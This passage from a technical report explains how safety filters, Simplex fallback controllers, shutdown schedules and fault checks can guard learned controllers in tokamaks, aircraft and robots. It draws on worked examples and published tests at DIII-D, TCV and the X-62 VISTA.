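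Some of these signals would transfer to the DIII-D network better than others. The network has no randomness, so repeated samples would be identical and their entropy would always be zero. Its internal activity would add no information beyond the readings. Novelty detection looks more promising, since it works on any list of numbers and needs no examples of failure. Forecasting is also possible in principle, because researchers have trained plasma simulators on past shots. However, those simulators predict some quantities poorly.

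Calibration may be harder than computing the score. DIII-D has records of many thousands of shots, but conventional controllers ran nearly all of them, and a learned controller may take the plasma through different states. The error statistics for the newer learned controllers cover 11 shots. Even if all of them were suitable for calibration, they could not guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in twelve. Physicists also deliberately change the heating, current and shape between shots, so a new shot often differs from earlier ones. A power plant that repeated the same pulse every day would suit conformal calibration much better than a research machine.

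Fusion researchers have so far mostly monitored the plasma instead of the controller. Examples include Koshizuka and Yaguchi's disruption predictors and a learned predictor of plasma instabilities in PACMAN, a control framework at DIII-D. Such monitors can warn of trouble whatever its cause, but they can detect a learned controller's bad command only once it has begun to affect the plasma. A monitor that also examined the proposed command, as ReAP does, might warn a few steps earlier. With steps of a quarter of a millisecond, the extra warning would help only if an automatic system were ready to respond.

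## What can stop the sequence after a warning?

A warning prevents harm only if a safe response exists and can take effect within the lead time. Stopping a robot arm no longer helps once it is holding a wet vial over a hotplate, and switching off a plasma's controller never helps. Engineers therefore have to choose a response before the run and check that it will work from the state the machine will be in when the warning comes.

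### Responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What happens | What it needs | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the command | The system cuts any command outside a fixed range to the nearest permitted value | A safe range for each command | Usually small |
| Correct the command | A filter replaces the command with a similar, safe one | A model of the plant and a good estimate of its state | Slightly worse performance |
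| Hand over | A fallback controller takes control | A state from which the fallback can recover | Worse performance until the learned controller returns |
| Shut down | The machine goes to a resting state | A tested way of getting there | The rest of the run |

Fixed limits are the simplest to build, but they apply to each command separately and don't account for the state of the plant. At PSI, combinations of settings sometimes tripped an interlock even though each setting was within its permitted range.

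### Correcting a command

A barrier-function filter sits between the learned controller and the machine. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_learned|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The inequality is the barrier condition introduced earlier, with h as the safety margin. The filter chooses from the commands that satisfy this condition and sends the one closest to the learned controller's. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) points out that engineers can add such a filter to a drone without completely redesigning its flight control.

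Take the scalar plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) again, with a power supply that can send at most 0.1 in either direction. The plant can't recover from deviations above 0.5, so for positive deviations the margin is h = 0.5 − x. Suppose the margin may shrink by at most 20 percent per step.

| Deviation x | Margin h | Highest command the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.060 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.020 |
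| 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.060 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.096 |

If the network sends no correction at x = 0.4, the filter sends −0.06 instead. If the network sends −0.09, the filter passes it on unchanged.

The filter works here because the margin measures the distance to the point of no recovery. Suppose damage occurs at x = 1 and an engineer instead uses the distance to damage, h = 1 − x. At x = 0.5, this filter would accept a command of zero, which would take the plant to 0.6, where it can no longer recover. Above 0.75, satisfying the filter's rule would require a stronger correction than the supply can deliver. Real machines have the same problem whenever their actuators are limited.

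### Handing over to a trusted controller

In a Simplex arrangement, a simple, well-understood controller is ready to take over from the learned one. If K is the set of states from which the trusted controller can recover, the switching condition is:

Leave the learned controller in charge only if every state it could produce before the trusted controller can act lies in K.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the learned one does, and suggests computing reachable sets during operation to decide when to switch.

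In the scalar plant, K contains all deviations below 0.5. The worst command the learned controller can send is 0.1 in the wrong direction, which takes x to 1.2x + 0.1. This stays below 0.5 only if x is below 0.333, so the switch has to happen there. If the trusted controller needs longer to take over, the switch has to happen earlier:

| Steps before the trusted controller can act | Deviation at which to switch |
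|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.079 |
| 4 | The learned controller can never be in charge |

With a delay of four steps, the worst commands could take the plant from zero to 0.54 before anyone could intervene, so even a perfect fallback controller would not help.

Delays on real hardware can be longer than the computing time. *FastBridge* (2026) reports four collision-free flights by a real quadrotor with a safety filter. The filter's loop took 34 milliseconds on average, but the median age of a command was about 82 milliseconds and the oldest was 153. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 41 centimetres in 82 milliseconds.

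*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a Simplex system for a wheeled robot with a learned controller. On a smoothly curving path, the system hardly used the trusted controller. On a square path it did switch, and the sharp turns created worst cases that the reachability analysis had not covered. One version had a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, so a single switch could keep the robot in its slower, safer mode for longer than many tokamak shots last.

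### A test on a fighter jet

An aircraft's recovery limit has no one-line formula like the scalar plant's. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails that finds the limit by simulation. During flight, the system repeatedly simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The state is recoverable if the simulated turn breaks no safety limit and ends in a condition that the same manoeuvre can maintain. The margin h is the smallest safety margin in that simulation.

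Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, where λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive and 1 otherwise

With β = 1, the fallback has 5 percent of the control at a margin of 3, 50 percent at 0.7 and 100 percent at zero.

Singletary and colleagues tested the system in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot deliberately flew at the limits. Different tests used a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (about 5,700 and 6,900 metres), a virtual wall, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g for the load on the pilot. The aircraft never crossed the wall or the altitude limits. The measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the system limited only the commanded load and the aircraft's response to commands was more complicated than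 in the model.

Two side effects also appeared. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth. The guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary during descents to the floor. A stronger fallback would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted to leave the pilot more control.

A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a faulty network, and the filter does the same calculation whether the command comes from a pilot or a network. However, a network can change its commands much faster than a pilot can move a stick. Fourteen successes would also be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, even if the tests had been a random sample of flying conditions. The guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a point mass flying without wind.

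### How PACMAN handles faults

No published test appears to have put a barrier filter or a formal Simplex switch around a learned plasma controller. The most detailed public account of protections at a tokamak is *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, which describes PACMAN, short for Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning. PACMAN processes data in four blocks:

1. The input block collects the latest measurements and checks them for errors. It checks, for example, whether the calculation of the plasma's shape converged, whether the temperature is above zero and whether the newest reading is too old.
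2. The model block runs the trained networks, such as one that predicts an instability. If the inputs have errors, the models that need them don't run.
3. The controller block turns predictions into commands. A controller sends nothing if any input or model it depends on has an error.
4. The output block compares the commands from all controllers. If two of them conflict, it sends neither and informs the operators. It then applies final clamps, which are minimum and maximum values for gas valves, beam power, microwave power, mirror angles and certain coil currents.

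The controllers cannot exchange information, so PACMAN can detect a conflict only at the output block. The paper calls the current rule "naive". If one controller proposes −0.09 and another −0.10 in the scalar plant at x = 0.1, either command would work, but under this rule the plant would receive no correction and the deviation would grow to 0.12. The developers suggest that a future version could add commands together, with one controller setting a base level and another making small adjustments.

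PACMAN stops sending requests when something looks wrong. Its developers acknowledge the main weakness of this rule: "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action." A future version might start a planned shutdown instead. For now, sending nothing is probably tolerable in most cases because PACMAN makes high-level requests, such as a total beam power, while other programs control the magnets. The same rule would be much riskier for a network that controls the magnetic coils directly, like DIII-D's learned shape controller.

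Some events are too fast for PACMAN, which runs in cycles of milliseconds. In a vertical displacement event, the plasma moves uncontrollably up or down, and the event can develop and end in a disruption in less than one millisecond. The paper says PACMAN would be inappropriate for such events. Protecting against them requires a faster system or keeping the plasma out of states where vertical motion grows quickly.

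### Acting at 10 percent risk

One of the controllers in PACMAN responds to predictions of tearing instabilities. The predictor estimates the probability that one will appear within a chosen time. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025, *Interpreting AI for Fusion*) trained it on 6,050 DIII-D shots, of which 1,476 had tearing instabilities, and its AUROC was 0.85.

The response uses gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves aimed by steerable mirrors. Normally they drive current in a broad region away from the plasma's centre. When the estimated risk passes 10 percent, the controller redirects the first gyrotron's beam to the magnetic surface where the tearing would start. At 20 percent it redirects the second, and so on. A smoothing filter on the risk estimate keeps a single bad reading from moving the mirrors. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*,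 by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, explains that each gyrotron returns to its normal use when the risk falls below its threshold.

This makes the response proportional to the evidence. Another proposal for ITER is to aim microwaves at these surfaces all the time, but according to *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D*, that would use more heating power than necessary.

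The dedicated experiment had 11 shots. In the reference shot, without active control, a tearing mode appeared at 2,700 milliseconds, and the predictor had flagged it at 2,300. Three later shots repeated the unstable conditions with the controller active, and no tearing mode appeared. The predictor failed in two shots at lower plasma current, where a different kind of instability triggered the tearing. The predictor received no measurements that would have revealed this trigger, so the controller could not have responded in time.

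Successful prevention also makes a predictor harder to evaluate. When the predicted risk rises and the controller moves the mirrors, a shot with no instability looks the same whether the controller prevented one or responded to a false alarm. Only comparison shots without the controller can distinguish the two, and those shots would be dangerous on a large reactor.

### A time budget

Published figures roughly indicate how much time such a response leaves. *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes PACMAN's developers as saying that a model predicts a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead and that the framework typically runs in about 20 milliseconds. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* lists 100 milliseconds as the time a change in mirror angle takes to affect the plasma.

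| Step | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | | 200 ms |
| One control cycle | 20 ms | 180 ms |
| Steering the mirror | 100 ms | 80 ms |

The sum is illustrative, because the three figures don't describe the same shot or the same quantity. The 20 milliseconds is typical of the whole framework, whereas the tearing controller's target was under 10 milliseconds. The 200 milliseconds is even less certain. Farre-Kaga and colleagues give it as the approximate warning needed to re-aim the microwaves and change the plasma, and report that most of their predictions came more than 500 milliseconds ahead. If the full response does take 200 milliseconds, a 200-millisecond warning leaves no margin for delay.

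The warning time matters most. The same two steps take 120 milliseconds, so a 500-millisecond warning would leave 380 milliseconds. Rothstein and colleagues mention warnings of more than 100 milliseconds, but a warning of exactly 100 milliseconds would come 20 milliseconds too late.

Smaller delays also add up. Some plasma measurements are updated only every 20 milliseconds, so the data may already be 20 milliseconds old when a cycle begins. *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (2026) explains that 10 milliseconds is too short to find the best mirror angle by tracing the microwaves' path, which takes several runs of the tracing program. The second gyrotron starts later than the first. If the risk takes another 60 milliseconds to climb from 10 to 20 percent, the second gyrotron has only 20 of the 80 milliseconds left.

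### Why a shutdown needs its own plan

Shutting down a tokamak means ramping down the plasma's current and energy, which is dangerous in itself. Wang and colleagues note that most disruptions in a recent high-performance campaign at JET occurred during this phase. One reason is the density limit. A plasma becomes likely to disrupt when its Greenwald fraction approaches 1:

Greenwald fraction = density × π × (minor radius)² / current

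The minor radius is half the plasma's width. Density is in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, and current is in millions of amperes. If the fraction is 0.8 and the operator cuts the current by a fifth before the density changes, the fraction rises to 1. Particles leave the plasma slowly, so the density can't fall as fast as the current. Shrinking the plasma lowers the fraction, but shrinking it too fast can set off other instabilities, and a smaller plasma may also lose the stabilising effect of the nearby wall.

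In their experiments at TCV, Wang and colleagues looked for a schedule that avoids all of these limits. Their plasma model combines simple equations for energy and particles with small neural networks, and simulates about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor. They used reinforcement learning to test schedules for the current, beam power and plasma shape under randomly varied conditions. The score penalised time, remaining current and remaining energy, with large extra penalties if more than 5 percent of the simulated plasmas crossed a limit.

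The goal was to reduce a plasma's current from 140 kiloamperes to 40, with no more than 0.5 kilojoules of stored energy. With the old schedule, two plasmas had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes and 4 kilojoules. The team used two of the experiment's nine shots to fix an old software fault. A disruption led the team to add gap errors to the training, and all five remaining shots ended at low current and energy.

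The stored energy at the end was significantly lower than in five earlier high-performance shots (p = 0.0025). The final current was also significantly lower (p = 0.024), but the difference was not significant when the two debugging shots were included (p = 0.12). Wang and colleagues advise caution because the samples are small and a tokamak's condition drifts. Even an incomplete ramp-down can be worthwhile, since a disruption at 0.5 kilojoules releases an eighth of the energy of one at 4 kilojoules.

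During one of the two shots with 20 percent more current, TCV lost heating-beam power, and a tearing mode was present when the ramp-down began. The training had included neither problem. The plasma moved well outside the predicted range but did not disrupt. One such result doesn't show that the schedule can tolerate hardware failures, which Wang and colleagues list as future work. This gap matters because a shutdown after an alarm is more likely than a routine one to begin with something already broken.

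A controller that adapts to broken equipment might help. Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, describes ECHO, which adjusts the power and aim of the remaining gyrotrons if some fail during a shot. For shutdowns, Wang and colleagues mention preparing a library of schedules for different situations. The schedules must be ready before an alarm because retraining the model and the schedule took up to ten hours.

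### What people can do, and when

*AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) quotes Rothstein as saying that a focused human operator can respond "on the order of seconds". A human therefore cannot make any decision within the 200-millisecond budget.

| Time available | What a person can usefully do |
|---|---|
| Less than a second | Nothing during the event; choose limits and responses in advance |
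| Several seconds to minutes | Take manual control, confirm a stop or choose between prepared responses |
| Between runs | Find the cause, repair sensors, change the training or the plan |
| Hours | Inspect the equipment and repeat doubtful measurements |

In the fusion experiments, people contributed most between runs. PACMAN reports input errors and command conflicts to the control room, so the staff can fix a sensor before the next shot. At TCV, the researchers worked out why the plasma had moved vertically and changed the training, which no automatic response could have done.

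A person can usually help during a run only if the machine has a state in which it can wait safely. An aircraft can keep circling, and a laboratory robot can often put down its vial and switch off the heating. A plasma has no such state, and a driverless taxi has one only in some places, as the Cruise collision and the San Francisco power cut showed. At PSI, where the controller acts every ten seconds, an operator could in principle approve every command, but hardly anyone could stay attentive through a whole night of correct ones. An alarm that calls the operator when losses start to rise would make better use of their attention.

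### The cost of stopping needlessly

Most alarms can be false when failures are rare, so the cost of a needless response matters. A response is worth making if

p × s × L > c

where p is the probability of failure, s is the chance that the response prevents it, L is the harm it would do, and c is the cost of responding. If p is 10 percent and the response works 80 percent of the time, it is worth making only if it costs less than 8 percent of the harm. Re-aiming one gyrotron costs a little current drive and could easily pass this test. Ending the shot might not.

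A shutdown can also cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Suppose an emergency ramp-down disrupts one plasma in five. An operator who starts a ramp-down whenever the estimated risk of disruption reaches 10 percent would double the number of disruptions, though they might occur at lower energy. Better ramp-down schedules therefore also let operators respond to weaker warnings.

### When the fallback uses the same faulty sensor

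Filters and fallback controllers both depend on measurements of the plant's state, which often come from the same sensors the learned controller uses. In the scalar plant, suppose the true deviation is 0.45 but the sensor reads 0.25. The reading is below the Simplex switch's threshold of 0.333, so the switch leaves the learned controller in control. If the network then sends no correction, the deviation grows to 0.54 and the plant can no longer be recovered. The sensor fault is a common cause, because it gives the controller a wrong input and disables its protection at the same time.

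*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes three flights among nine obstacles without a collision. A single motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and motion, and the flight controller and its safety filter ran on the same onboard computer. The flights are good evidence that the filter works with accurate measurements, but they did not test what happens if the motion-capture system gives wrong measurements.

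Engineers can allow for small errors by adding a buffer. If the sensor in the scalar plant can be wrong by at most 0.05, switching at a reading of 0.283 instead of 0.333 restores the guarantee. In trials with a ground robot, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) found that the calculated margin occasionally dropped slightly below zero, perhaps because of measurement noise or an inaccurate model. The robot hit nothing because the filter treated every obstacle as larger than it was, but the mathematical guarantee did not apply while the margin was negative.

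A buffer can't cover an error of unknown size. PACMAN's input checks catch missing, outdated and impossible values, but a plausible wrong value could pass them and reach every model and controller that uses it. The final clamps would still keep the beam power within its range, because they check only the command, not plasma measurements. But they could not detect that the plasma needed less power. An independent sensor could, preferably one with its own power supply and its own connection to the fallback controller.
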